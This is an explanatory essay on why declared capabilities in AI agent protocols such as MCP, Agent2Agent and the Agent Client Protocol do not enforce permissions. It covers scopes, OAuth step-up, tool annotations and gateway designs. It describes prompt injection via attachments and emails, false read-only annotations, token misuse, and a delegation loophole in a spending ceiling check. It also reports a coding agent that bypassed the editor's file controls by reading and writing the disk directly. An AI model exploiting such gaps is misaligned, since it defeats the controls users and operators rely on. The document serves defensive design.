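# Capability negotiation and enforcement in AI agent protocols

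## Why a declared capability is not a permission

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as looking up an order, sending an email or changing a row in a database, and carries them out through tools. Most of those tools belong to somebody else's system, so agents reach them through protocols, which are shared formats for finding a tool, calling it and getting a result back. One widely used protocol is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024.

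In capability negotiation, the two sides of a call exchange lists of the protocol versions and features they support, either before the call or during it. Enforcement happens when a component refuses a call that should not go through. Negotiation does not provide enforcement, although the vocabulary makes it easy to think it does.

### The path of one call

Suppose a shop runs a support agent. A customer asks for a refund on order 1042, which cost her $80, and the agent sets out to issue it.

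The agent runs in an application called the host. The host contains one or more clients, which connect the agent to services. In the Model Context Protocol, each client communicates with exactly one server, the program that offers the tools. The server usually sits in front of another system, the domain, which owns a set of data and the rules for changing it. In the shop, the domain is the order system, with its records of payments and refunds.

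The host starts by fetching each server's list of tools. Every entry has a name, a description and a specification of the inputs. The host merges the lists and passes them to the model, which reads the customer's message alongside them and produces a structured request for one tool. At this point the request is only text, because the model has no connection of its own to the shop. As the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* sets out, the host intercepts the request and routes it to the right server. Without its metadata, the message that the client sends would look something like this:

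```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "refund_order",
    "arguments": { "order_id": "1042", "amount": 80 }
  }
}
```

The server checks the message, translates it into the format the order system accepts, and sends it on. The order system changes its records and pays out the money. The result returns the same way and enters the model's conversation as more text.

The host has the whole conversation, while the server gets the tool's name, the arguments, some metadata and (on a remote connection) usually an access token. One of MCP's design principles is that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or look into other servers. That protects privacy, but it also means that the server has no way to check whether the customer asked for $80 or the model misread $8. The order system typically receives even less about the conversation, but only it has the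 current state of the order. The host and the model have at best a copy from the last time the agent looked.

Three components on this path could stop the refund: the host can withhold the call, the server can reject it, and the order system can block the change to its records. Each is a possible enforcement point, meaning a component that can refuse a call. I would not count the model, because it may decline to request a refund in one conversation but request it when the wording is different. Enforcement matters most for state-changing operations, which are calls that alter data or the outside world, because a mistaken refund moves money, while a mistaken lookup wastes a second or leaks a record.

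### Four things that look alike

A *declared capability* is a protocol feature that a client or server lists as supported. A server with tools declares something like `"tools": {"listChanged": true}`, which means that it offers tools and can send a notice when the list changes. A client might declare `"elicitation": {}`, which means that it can put a server's question to the user. Clients now attach their declarations to every request instead of sending them in an opening handshake, which the Model Context Protocol (2026) retired in July. A client can only call tools on a server that has declared them, but the declaration doesn't give anyone permission to make a particular call, because it doesn't specify a caller, an order or an amount.

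The tools page of the Model Context Protocol treats declaring a capability and controlling access as separate duties. Servers must declare the tools capability, and they must also "implement proper access controls". *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP security, still conflates the two when it places governance partly in "the capabilities handshake", next to runtime permissions. The survey itself describes that handshake as listing features such as resources, logging and prompts, and a list of features cannot block a request for a refund. The survey is more convincing when it points to the host, which can intercept a request to delete a file and hold it until a user or a policy approves.

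*Authentication* establishes who is calling. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) request normally includes the client's name and version, but the client fills these in itself, for debugging and compatibility, so they don't prove its identity. An access token is better evidence. It is a string that an authorization server issues, typically after a user consents. MCP's authorization rules require the client to send the token with every HTTP request and the server to check that the token is meant only for that server. Support for these rules is optional, and servers that run as local processes take their credentials from the environment instead. A valid token ties the call to access that somebody granted, but it doesn't show why the model made the call.

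A *scope* is a named permission attached to an access token, such as permission to issue refunds. If the token lacks a scope the operation needs, the server should return an error that names the missing scope, and the client can then request a token that includes it. The shop's agent holds a refund scope with a $100 limit. The scope is only a label, so the shop also needs a rule that links that label to the $100 limit.

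*Authorization* of an operation is the decision whether this caller may do this operation on this resource now. MCP's authorization rules deal mostly with how clients obtain and present tokens, but they also let a server work out the required scopes from the arguments of a request. A server could therefore demand a higher scope for a $500 refund than for a $5 one. For this reason, I think *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), by the security company Semgrep, goes too far when it argues that the existing machinery can settle whether a user may use a server, but not whether one specific operation should have access to one specific resource. Still, the remedy on offer after such a refusal is a token with wider scope, and some refusals have nothing to do with scope. For example, a customer who has already had most of her money back can't be refunded the full amount, whatever scope the token has.

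### Two senses of "capability"

Computer security used the word "capability" in its own sense long before AI agents existed. In the mid-1960s, operating-system researchers proposed giving each running computation a list of capabilities. Each entry pointed to one object, such as a segment of memory, and recorded whether the computation could read, write or execute it. Programs referred to a segment by the position of its entry in the list, so a program could not refer to a segment that was not on its list.

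*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a capability as "an unforgeable ticket" that, when presented, is sufficient proof that the holder may use the object named on it. "Capability token" is a clearer name for this, because its properties are nearly opposite to those of a declared capability. A declared capability is only information, so a program gains no access by copying it, whereas a capability token gives its holder access.

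MCP's tools page uses both senses of "capability". It describes a server that keeps a shopping basket between calls. The server issues an identifier for the basket, called a handle, and the agent passes it back each time it adds an item. The page warns that a handle "is a name, not a capability", so a server with authentication should check the caller's authorization against it on every call. Here "capability" has its security sense, but elsewhere the page tells servers to declare their "tools capability". On a server without authentication, the handle does become a sort of capability token, since anyone who has it can use the basket. The page therefore recommends handles that are hard to guess and that expire. An order number such as 1042 would be unsuitable because anyone could guess it.

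### Checking every access, and knowing whose authority it is

Two ideas from this older literature come up again and again in arguments about agents.

Complete mediation is one of eight design principles in *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, the first part of Saltzer and Schroeder's paper: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that a system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. They also concluded that designers should be skeptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because when somebody's authority changes, every remembered result has to change too. In July 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, similarly advised server developers to check ownership on the server's side, on every call, against the caller's identity.

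Read literally, though, this is a principle about authority, and an operation can become wrong while everyone's authority stays exactly the same. Saltzer and Schroeder came close to that problem. They mentioned rules that depend on the content of the data, such as letting someone read only the salaries below $15,000, and left them to other research. They also described the protected subsystem, a bundle of programs and data in which only those programs can touch the data directly, so that whoever builds it can enforce any rule they can program. The shop's order system is a protected subsystem in this sense, provided that every refund really does go through it. (The paper also uses the word "domain", but for the set of objects that a user or program can currently reach.)

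The other idea is the confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler collected usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so the operators gave the compiler a license to write to that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had a license for that directory, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

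Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the operators and the user, and could not specify which one it was using for a given file. Checking file names would not have fixed this, since the directory held other sensitive files and some users had legitimate reasons to write there. Tymshare added a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities, but soon found that some programs needed more than two. Hardy preferred capability tokens. The operators give the compiler a token for the statistics file, and the user passes in a token for the output file. A user without access to the billing file has no token for that file, and so cannot pass one to the compiler.

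An agent is in much the same position as that compiler. It holds the shop's authority to issue refunds but acts on messages from customers who have no such authority. If a customer gives the number of a stranger's order, or hides instructions in an attachment, and the model complies, the server receives a well-formed call with a valid token. Semgrep adds that a client connected to many servers accumulates authority from all of them, so text arriving through the email server can trigger a command on another server. A capability token valid only for order 1042 would help, because a call naming the stranger's order would arrive without a token for that order.

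### The refund that was fine a minute ago

The agent looks up order 1042 and finds that $80 was paid and nothing has been refunded. While it works, a colleague on the support team refunds $50 on the same order, directly in the order system. The agent then requests an $80 refund, but only $30 remains refundable.

| What the shop relied on | What it established | After the $50 refund |
|---|---|---|
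| Declared capability | The server offers tools | Still true |
| Authentication | The call comes from the shop's own agent | Still true |
| Refund scope | The agent may issue refunds of up to $100 | Still true, and $80 is under the limit |
| The agent's lookup | $80 is refundable on order 1042 | False: $30 is |

If the order system carries out the call, the customer gets $130 back on an $80 purchase. The cause is a time-of-check to time-of-use gap, the interval between checking a condition and acting on it, in which the condition can change. Nobody tricked anyone, so this is not a confused deputy problem. An ownership check would pass because the order still belongs to the same customer. A capability token for refunding up to $80 on order 1042 would also pass if the shop issued it before the colleague stepped in and nothing compared it with the balance. The order system holds the $30 balance,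 so it is well placed to reject the call.

There are three views on where to decide whether an agent's action is allowed. The first is to settle permissions in advance, through scopes, limits and consent. The second is to put a checkpoint between the agent and the tool and inspect every call there. The third is to let the system that owns the data decide at the moment of change. They differ on four questions: whether a permission agreed in advance limits what the agent does, whether a valid caller is necessarily authorized to perform the operation, whether an earlier check still holds when the action runs, and what prevents a retried action from taking effect twice, for example when the agent sends it again after losing the reply.

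## How agent protocols negotiate capabilities

Until July 2026, every connection under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) had to open with a handshake in which the client and server listed what each could handle. The shop's client could not have sent its refund request as the first message. Software that has not migrated still works this way, as does a protocol for coding agents discussed below.

### The original handshake

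The client went first, with an `initialize` request. Without its message number, the one from the shop might have looked like this:

```json
{
  "method": "initialize",
  "params": {
    "protocolVersion": "2025-11-25",
    "capabilities": { "elicitation": {} },
    "clientInfo": { "name": "shop-support", "version": "2.2" }
  }
}
```

The server answered in the same form:

```json
{
  "result": {
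    "protocolVersion": "2025-11-25",
    "capabilities": { "tools": { "listChanged": true } },
    "serverInfo": { "name": "order-server", "version": "1.4" }
  }
}
```

Until the server answered, the client was not supposed to send anything except pings, which test whether the other side is still there. The client then sent an `initialized` notification to signal to the server that normal work could begin.

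This exchange settled the protocol version, the optional features and the identity of the software. MCP names its versions by date. The client offered the newest version it supported, and the server either repeated that date or named another, normally its own newest. A client that did not support the server's choice was expected to disconnect.

The client listed features that a server might use, including elicitation (putting a question to the user) and sampling (running a prompt through the client's language model on the server's behalf). The server's list covered what it offered: tools, prompt templates, readable resources and log messages. Each side also gave its software's name and version.

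The server's list showed that it had tools, but not which ones. The client had to ask for those separately, with a `tools/list` request.

Model Context Protocol's *Lifecycle* (2025), part of the protocol's March 2025 version, specifies that both sides "should" use only the capabilities they have negotiated. By November 2025, the protocol had tightened this to "must". Technical standards allow exceptions to "should" but not to "must", so software that used a capability it had not negotiated now violated the standard. The new wording did not add a component to detect such violations.

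The Model Context Protocol, including its handshake, takes some inspiration from the Language Server Protocol, which lets many code editors share one program that understands, say, Python. Microsoft's *Language Server Protocol* explains that capabilities are declared because not every language server supports every feature. A server might be able to find the definition of a function but be unable to search a whole project for symbols. An editor can learn this from the declaration and leave the search out of its menus. If the declaration is wrong, the user gets a menu item that does nothing.

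### Capabilities on every request

The specification of July 28, 2026 removed both the handshake and the session. A session was the period during which a server remembered a client. On web connections, the server could issue an ID for it, which the client then repeated in every request. Now each request has to contain everything the server needs to process it. With its metadata, the shop's refund call looks like this:

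```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "refund_order",
    "arguments": { "order_id": "1042", "amount": 80 },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": { "elicitation": {} },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "shop-support", "version": "3.0"
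      }
    }
  }
}
```

Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires a request to include the protocol version and the client's capabilities, and recommends including the client's name and version. The list of capabilities may be empty, which means that the client supports no optional features. A server must reject a request that lacks a required field. The sample request in the protocol's release announcement would therefore be rejected as printed by a server that follows the specification, because its metadata contains only the client's name and version.

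Servers must not infer capabilities from earlier requests. If the shop's client declares elicitation in one request and leaves it out of the next, the server has to treat it as unsupported for the second request, even if both came over the same connection. A connection no longer represents a single conversation, and a client can use one to send requests from several.

Suppose the shop has its own rule that the user must confirm any refund above $50. Its server can't reach the user directly, so it answers the refund call with a result of type `input_required`, which contains the question. The client asks the user and resends the original call with the answer attached. This only works if the client supports elicitation. If the request didn't declare that capability, the server must return an error that lists it as missing, and the $80 refund does not go through.

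So a declaration can affect whether money moves, but only because the shop had written a confirmation rule. The declaration also doesn't guarantee that a human will see the question. A client could declare elicitation and answer yes automatically, and the server would receive the same message as if a person had answered.

The July version of the Model Context Protocol also requires that servers ask questions only while they are processing a request from the client, which the protocol previously only recommended. Every question that reaches a user should therefore trace back to something the user or the agent started.

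Version negotiation now happens through errors as well. If the server doesn't support the version named in a request, it returns an error listing the versions it does support, and the client tries again with one of those.

A client can learn all this in advance by sending a `server/discover` request. According to Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026), the reply lists the server's supported versions and capabilities. It can also include the server's name and instructions for the language model on using the server. The reply specifies how long a client may cache it, which is an hour in the published example. Every server must support `server/discover`, but clients may skip it and handle any errors as they occur. The server's name is self-reported, like the client's, so clients should not base security decisions on it.

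Extensions to the core protocol, such as Tasks for long-running jobs, use the same lists. If only one side supports an extension, Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026) requires that side to fall back to the core protocol or reject the request.

A client that supports only the new protocol version will fail against an older server that expects a handshake. The server might return an error, not respond, or even process the request under the old rules. Clients that support both versions can test the server first and fall back to the handshake if necessary.

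### Why the handshake and sessions went

The main reason was load balancing. A busy service runs many copies of its server behind a load balancer, which spreads requests among them. With a handshake, only the copy that negotiated with a client held the results, and the client's next request could go to a different copy. Operators had to pin each client to one copy or give all the copies a shared session store. If a copy crashed, the clients pinned to it lost their sessions and had to start over.

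SEP-2575, the proposal that removed the handshake from the Model Context Protocol, rejected making it optional because developers of clients and servers would have had to build and test two ways of working. Every request instead carries the same few fields, which is repetitive but lets any copy of the server handle any request.

Making sessions optional would have been enough for load balancing. Alexander (2026) makes the case for abolishing them in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (SEP-2567). After more than a year, clients still handled sessions differently. ChatGPT opened a new one for every tool call. Most desktop programs opened one at launch and kept it until the user quit, and web clients typically opened one per page load. Almost no client resumed an old session after a restart.

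The specification did not settle the matter, so a developer who stored a shopping basket under the session could not predict how long the basket would last. It would disappear before the agent could add a second item in ChatGPT, while in a desktop program every conversation in the window would share it. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a related hazard, in which two conversations share state through one server and instructions from one influence the other.

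Sessions would have been awkward even if they had been clearly defined. Alexander gives the example of an agent that sends several subagents to research products. They should all fill the same basket, but each needs its own web browser. If they share a session, they interfere with each other's browsing, and if each has its own, they end up with separate baskets. Under the new design, the server issues a handle for each basket and each browser, and the agent passes the handles to the subagents that need them.

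Sessions also made tool lists hard to reuse. The protocol let a server show different tools in different sessions, so a client had to fetch the list again for every subagent and every server, even if the tools never changed. A database server might list its `query` tool only after the agent called `connect_database`. The new version forbids lists that change as a side effect of another call, so that server now lists `query` from the start and rejects any `query` call without a valid connection ID. Servers may still show different tools to callers with different credentials.

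To estimate how much software the removal would break, Alexander cites an automated survey of 1,000 randomly chosen open-source MCP servers, in which a language model classified each code repository:

| Use of the session ID | Share of servers |
|---|---|
| No reference to it in the application's own code | 90.0% |
| Standard code that matches sessions to connections | 3.5% |
| Set up but never read | 2.8% |
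| Application state stored under it | 2.5% |
| Routing by a proxy or gateway | 0.7% |
| Authorization data bound to it | 0.5% |

The survey supports the claim that few developers would have to rewrite anything, but it is weaker evidence about how many servers keep state between calls. Servers that run as local processes never had a session ID, but Alexander says they are the most common kind that keeps state, which they hold in memory while running. They are presumably in the 90% row. The survey also counts repositories, not traffic, so a gateway that serves thousands of people gets the same weight as an abandoned hobby project.

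The bottom row covers only about five servers, but it bears most directly on enforcement. Those servers stored data such as a user's access token claims under the session ID, so part of an earlier login carried over to later calls. The security section of SEP-2575 rules out relying on the opening exchange in this way: "every request must be independently authenticated and authorized." It does not specify how a server should decide whether to allow a particular refund. MCP's own authorization rules also remain optional.

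### Roots

MCP's roots feature looked much more like a restriction than the others did. It let a client give a server a list of folders to work in, for example `file:///home/ana/invoices`. The client declared support for roots, the server requested the list, and the client sent it, often based on the project the user had open.

The official Model Context Protocol page on roots describes them as "informational guidance rather than an access-control mechanism". Servers should stay within the folders listed as roots and check file paths against them, but the protocol does not force them to. Enforcement would be difficult because a local server is an ordinary program on the user's computer and opens files through the operating system, not the client. Confining it requires limiting what the operating system lets it open, for instance by running it under a restricted account.

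Roots do not confine a server to its folders, but it is easy to see why people thought they did. The same page suggests that a client could let users "select directories and files the server should have access to", which sounds like granting access. Model Context Protocol's *Roots*, part of the documentation for the official Ruby library, says that roots "define the boundaries of where a server can operate", so a developer who read only that could reasonably conclude that a server cannot leave its folders.

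MCP deprecated roots in the July 2026 version, but they will keep working until at least July 2027. The proposal behind the decision, SEP-2577, points out that few clients and servers used roots and that servers could ignore them. It recommends naming the folder in a tool's arguments or in the server's configuration instead. *Provide roots*, a page in the documentation for MCP's TypeScript library, says that "nothing replaces" the old request. A folder name in a tool's arguments is no more of a barrier than a root was, but it does make clear which folder a call is about.

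### Agent2Agent's agent cards

Agent2Agent, a protocol Google introduced in April 2025, connects agents to other agents. An agent that accepts work publishes an agent card, a file that other software can read before sending a request. The card gives the agent's name and address, describes its skills, and explains how callers can authenticate. It also lists a few optional features, such as streaming (sending partial results while a job runs) and push notifications (contacting the caller when something changes).

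A card is closer to the reply to `server/discover` than to the old MCP handshake, because it describes only one side and a client can read it at any time. If the shop's refund agent listed "process refunds" as a skill, other agents would know where to send refund requests, but the refund agent would still have to decide which ones to grant.

### Coding agents and the editor's files

The Agent Client Protocol connects a code editor to a coding agent. The editor is the client, and the agent has the role that the server has in MCP. Version 1 still has a handshake, described in Agent Client Protocol's *Initialization*. The editor declares whether it can read text files for the agent, write them, and run terminal commands. The agent must treat any feature the editor leaves out as unsupported.

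Going through the editor gives an agent access to changes that the user has typed but not yet saved, which a program reading from the disk would miss. But an editor's developer might declare support for reading files and not for writing them, and wrongly believe that the agent can now only read.

An agent can still access files on its own when the editor withholds the feature. A user of Cursor, a coding tool with its own agent, posted a test on the company's forum under the title *ACP: honor clientCapabilities.fs for file delegation*. The test script created a file containing a secret string, declared that the editor could read and write files, and asked the agent for the file's contents. The agent read the file straight from the disk without calling the editor's read function, and the user reported that it wrote files the same way. The user complained that editors therefore could not control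 file access through the protocol.

This is one user's test of one agent. The script approved every permission request automatically, so the test can't show whether the agent would have respected a refusal. The script also declared the file features, so the test didn't cover what happens when they are withheld. Still, if an agent ignores the editor's functions when they are available, withholding them does not remove the agent's own.

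*ACP Protocol Support*, the documentation for a plugin that acts as a client, lists file reading and writing as unsupported and notes that agents have their own tools for writing. To reliably prevent writes, an editor would therefore have to run the agent in a restricted environment where the operating system blocks them.

A first draft of version 2 of the protocol, published on July 20, removes the client's file and terminal functions and the capabilities that declared them (Agent Client Protocol, 2026). Editors that want to offer such tools can provide an MCP server instead. Version 1 is unchanged. Software that translates between the two versions must reject a version 1 handshake that declares file support, because silently dropping the declaration would leave the editor waiting for calls that never come.

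### Acting outside a declaration

The protocols differ in how much they prescribe when somebody steps outside the declared features:

| Protocol | What happens | What the protocol prescribes |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | A request needs a client feature that the client did not declare | The server must return an error listing the missing feature |
| MCP | A client calls a method that the server does not support | The server must return a "method not found" error |
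| MCP | A server opens files outside the client's roots | Servers should stay inside, but the protocol does not enforce it |
| Agent2Agent | A caller asks for streaming or push notifications that the card does not offer | The agent must return an error |
| Agent Client Protocol, version 1 | The editor does not declare file writing | The agent must treat the editor's write function as unsupported, but can still use its own |

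The errors all concern features of the protocol, and they work because one side needs the other's cooperation. A server can't show a user a question unless the client displays it, and a caller can't receive a stream unless the agent sends one. But when a local server or a coding agent opens a file directly, no message passes through the protocol, so the other side has nothing to reject.

A party can also misbehave while using only the features it declared. Suppose the shop connects to a badly written server whose `lookup_order` tool issues a refund whenever it finds a complaint. The server correctly declared that it offers tools. The client sends a valid request with the right version and capabilities, and the server issues a refund and returns a valid result.

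## The first view: settle permissions in advance

Declaring a capability doesn't give the agent permission to use it, so someone with authority over the shop's refunds has to decide what the agent may do. On the first view, that person decides before the agent starts work. The support manager lets the agent read orders and issue refunds of up to $100, but do nothing else, and then leaves it to work within those limits.

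The best argument for settling permissions in advance is that a person can review a stable grant. The manager can read a short list of permissions at her desk, ask a colleague about it and compare it with last month's. The conversation also can't alter the list, so a customer who hides instructions in an attachment may change what the model requests but not what it is allowed to do. Security engineers call the aim least privilege, which means a program gets only the access its job requires. On this view, the manager works out that access once instead of two hundred times a day.

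Settling permissions in advance also makes the agent's work more predictable. If the client knows the limit, the agent can tell a customer at the start that a $300 refund needs a human colleague. The agent doesn't stop at every step to ask for approval.

Checking once also saves time. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, timed both approaches on software that companies use to share data. Checking authority only on admission added 0.05 milliseconds to each tool call, while checking before every call added 20.4 milliseconds, a difference of about a second over a 50-step plan. But a client that checks only on admission never detects that a permission has been withdrawn. With a check before every call, the first refusal came 34 milliseconds after the withdrawal. When the client reused each decision for five seconds, it let 99 more decisions through before the first refusal.

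All of this assumes that somebody reads the grant. Kadaboina (2026) recalls in *Anumati* building a system for a consumer technology company that recorded exactly which version of the terms of service each user had accepted. The median user spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen. This is one engineer's recollection of one unnamed company, but the figure will surprise few readers.

### How an agent gets its grant

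MCP's optional authorization rules build on OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one program limited access to an account on another service without handing over a password. The flow in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* would run like this for the shop:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it with status 401 and points to a file that names the authorization servers it trusts.
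2. The client looks up the authorization server and identifies itself. Its ID can be a web address that leads to a description of the client, so the two need no earlier arrangement.
3. The client opens a browser page at the authorization server. Its request names the scopes it wants and the one MCP server where it will use the token.
4. The manager logs in on that page and approves.
5. The browser passes a code back to the client, which exchanges it for the access token. The client must also present a secret that it generated at the start, so a thief who intercepts the code can't use it.
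6. The client repeats its original request with the token attached, and the server checks that the token is meant for it.

If a token weren't bound to one server, a malicious server that received it could use it on another server that trusts the same login system. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, calls this the most common exploit in production but gives no figures. A server also must not pass the client's token on to other systems.

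The server's first refusal should list the scopes to request. If it doesn't, the client requests every scope that the server publishes as supported. Under the specification, that published list is meant to contain only the minimum for basic use, so least privilege depends partly on the server's developer. If the shop's server lists refunds, deletions and data exports together, a client that follows the specification may ask the manager for all of them.

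Suppose she has approved only reading orders. When the agent tries to refund order 1042, the server refuses the request and identifies the missing scope. The client can then begin a step-up, which is a new authorization request for a wider token. The client requests the old scopes along with the new one, so that the agent keeps its access to orders, and then retries the refund. Permissions therefore accumulate, and the step-up flow has no step in which the client gives up the refund scope after the refund goes through.

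Step-up lets the manager start with a small grant, but she again has to make some decisions in the middle of the work, when she is most likely to approve a request without reading it. Dissanayaka describes it as "human-clicked OAuth stretched over an autonomous caller". OAuth records consent when the user makes the grant, and the agent may rely on that consent hundreds of calls later for something she never pictured. Dissanayaka wants the software around the agent to check that each escalation matches what the user intended, which OAuth does not do.

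A step-up also doesn't prove that a person was present. WorkOS, which sells login software, points out that MCP's step-up deals only with scopes. A separate standard, RFC 9470, covers how recently and how strongly a person authenticated, but MCP's authorization rules don't include it.

In a large company, individual users may not be the right people to decide on permissions. The July revision of MCP made Enterprise-Managed Authorization an official extension. Descope describes it as giving a governing role to the company's identity provider, the system that manages staff logins. This suits the first view, because an administrator is more likely than a busy employee to review a grant carefully.

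### The $80 refund as a scope

A refund scope is a plain string, such as `refunds:write`, and works well for separating kinds of operation. *feat(server): OAuth scope challenge support (step-up auth)* (SamMorrowDrums, 2026) proposes building scope checks into MCP's TypeScript library. A server would declare the scopes that each tool requires, and the library would compare them with the token's scopes before the tool runs. This would stop an agent with no refund scope, but it would treat refunds of $8 and $800 alike because both use the same tool.

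To separate amounts, the shop could define `refunds:up-to-100` and `refunds:up-to-500` and require whichever fits the call. It could even create `refunds:order-1042:up-to-80`, since MCP lets a server demand scopes that it has never published. But that scope encodes a small data record as a string, which the authorization server has to parse to show the manager a sensible question.

Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, give such records a proper place. Their proposed internet standard, known as RFC 9396, adds a field called `authorization_details` to OAuth requests. One of their examples is permission to transfer 45 euros to a particular merchant, which an ordinary scope can't express. For the refund, the client could send:

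```json
[{
  "type": "order_refund",
  "actions": ["refund"],
  "locations": ["https://orders.shop.example/mcp"],
  "identifier": "1042",
  "maximumAmount": { "currency": "USD", "amount": "80.00" }
}]
```

The standard supplies `actions`, `locations` and `identifier` for general use. The shop would define the type `order_refund` and the field for the amount. The authorization server must reject types and fields it doesn't recognize, so a misspelled limit causes an error instead of being ignored. The manager sees the details on the consent page. She can approve less than the client requested, and the page can let her fill in details the client left open, such as which order to refund.

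The authorization server then makes the approved details available to the server that receives the token. Lodderstedt and colleagues describe the two servers as enforcing the consent together. The shop's server would refuse a call for $90, or for order 1043, even though the token is valid.

The format is easy to get wrong because one record covers every combination of the values in its fields. A client that asks in a single record to read and write contacts and photos gets all four combinations. If it should only read contacts and write photos, it has to send two records.

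There is also no standard way to tell whether one grant is narrower than another. Permission to write includes permission to read in some systems but not in others, so developers have to program the meaning of every field into the authorization server. Clients have a similar problem, because RFC 9396 lets an authorization server list the types of record it supports but defines no standard way to describe what each type contains. The draft *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes publishing these descriptions and adding an error that a server can return when the details in a token are insufficient.

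Until something like that exists, the developers on both sides have to agree on the format beforehand. Banks can do that, but it works poorly for an agent that connects to a server for the first time. MCP's authorization rules do not list RFC 9396 among the standards they build on, so the shop would have to add support for it to its own client and servers.

Even a perfect record describes the refund as it stood when the manager approved it. After her colleague refunds $50, the record still allows $80. Each record also needs a person's approval and covers only one amount on one order. That is reasonable for a bank transfer, where the customer is present and paying attention. But a support agent that issues two hundred refunds a day would need two hundred approvals, and the manager would be back to answering prompts. She could instead approve a broader record that covers any order up to $100,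 with a daily total of $2,000, but then the shop's server has to keep a running total and decide at the time of each call whether the refund is within the limit.

### Tool annotations and the argument over them

To set sensible limits, the manager and the client need to know what each tool does. Since March 2025, MCP servers have been able to describe their tools in advance with annotations, four of which are yes-or-no hints about behavior:

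| Annotation | Meaning when true | Default | What a client might do when true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify its environment | False | Skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same arguments is safe | False | Retry after a failure |
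| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties or content | True | Inspect the output for untrusted text |

By default, a client should assume the worst about a tool without annotations: that it changes things, may destroy them, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. That is a fair description of `refund_order`, so the shop's server could leave its annotations out. Many servers omit annotations even from harmless tools, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

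The dispute is about how a client can use a label that a server wrote about itself. In a March 2026 blog post, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol recount how it began. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's two creators, agreed during the original review that the labels would be very useful if clients could trust them, but he wondered what use a client could make of a flag it knew was "not trustable". Basil Hosmer went further, arguing that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, including the tool's display title.

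As a compromise, the specification calls every annotation a hint, requires clients to distrust hints from servers they don't trust, and lets each client decide how much weight to give them. The reference page for the TypeScript library, Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema*, is closer to Hosmer's position. It says clients should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from untrusted servers.

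Hosmer's position on the four behavioral hints follows almost directly from the defaults. Since each default is the most cautious value, a server can change a careful client's behavior only by making it less careful. If an unknown server labels `delete_file` as read-only, a client that believes the label skips the confirmation that would have protected the file. An honest "destructive" label from the same server adds nothing, because the client should have assumed it already. However, the maintainers consider the title useful even from an untrusted server, since the worst outcome is a bad display name.

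The maintainers say in the March post that annotations "aren't enforcement". They say that anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool can't leak data should use network controls or a sandbox, a restricted environment for running the program. They argue that if a proposed annotation is valuable only when it is true, it belongs in the authorization layer or the software that runs the tool.

They still defend several uses. The most common is deciding when to ask the user. A client can let a trusted server's read-only tools run without asking but show a dialog before running `delete_file`. A company can also give more weight to annotations from its internal servers than to those from a server found on the internet, although most clients trust all installed servers equally.

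Annotations could also help people see what their tools do, but the maintainers knew of no client that let users filter tools by annotation or showed annotations in approval prompts. The closest feature in production was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of its users had turned on.

The most interesting use of these labels is as one input to a policy engine, a program that applies an organization's rules to each call. A rule might block tools that reach the outside world once a session has read private data. This helps with risks that come from combining tools. Searching emails is fairly safe alone, but an agent that can also read text from strangers and send messages can follow a malicious instruction in one email and forward the rest. A client might detect this danger by comparing labels across a session, even though no single tool's label reveals it. The engine should check the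 labels against other signals, because a false label would otherwise defeat the rule.

According to the maintainers, developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, while large companies want many more annotations. An interest group with participants from Microsoft, OpenAI, AWS, Cloudflare and Anthropic is working through the proposals. Its charter, published by the Model Context Protocol, limits it to recommendations. One of its open questions is whether annotations should be able to change between calls, which would mean that a manager could no longer review them just once.

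### Attempts to make an agreement binding

An advance agreement binds an agent only if some component checks the agent's calls against the agreement and can refuse those that violate it. Three recent designs try to provide such a component.

Michalak (2026), in *Agent Route Origin Authorization (AgentROA)*, borrows from internet routing, where signed records state which network may announce a given block of addresses. At the start of a session, the shop's policy system would issue a signed envelope that lists the tools the agent may call, an expiry time and, optionally, a spending ceiling. The agent attaches this envelope to its calls. A separate program, the Border Gateway, checks the envelope, forwards or refuses the call, and signs a receipt either way. If hidden instructions lead the model to call a tool that isn't on the list, the gateway still refuses the call, because it never reads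 the conversation and so can't be influenced by the instructions.

An agent can pass part of its job to another agent by signing a further record, which may keep or narrow the permissions but never widen them. If Cₙ is the set of permitted tools and Bₙ is the spending ceiling after n delegations, the draft requires Cₙ ⊆ Cₙ₋₁ and Bₙ ≤ Bₙ₋₁.

The procedure in the draft doesn't fully enforce the spending rule, because it compares spending ceilings only when both records contain one. Suppose the envelope allows $100. The agent delegates to a helper without including a ceiling, and the helper then delegates to a second helper with a ceiling of $5,000. The gateway has nothing to compare the $5,000 with, so it accepts the delegation.

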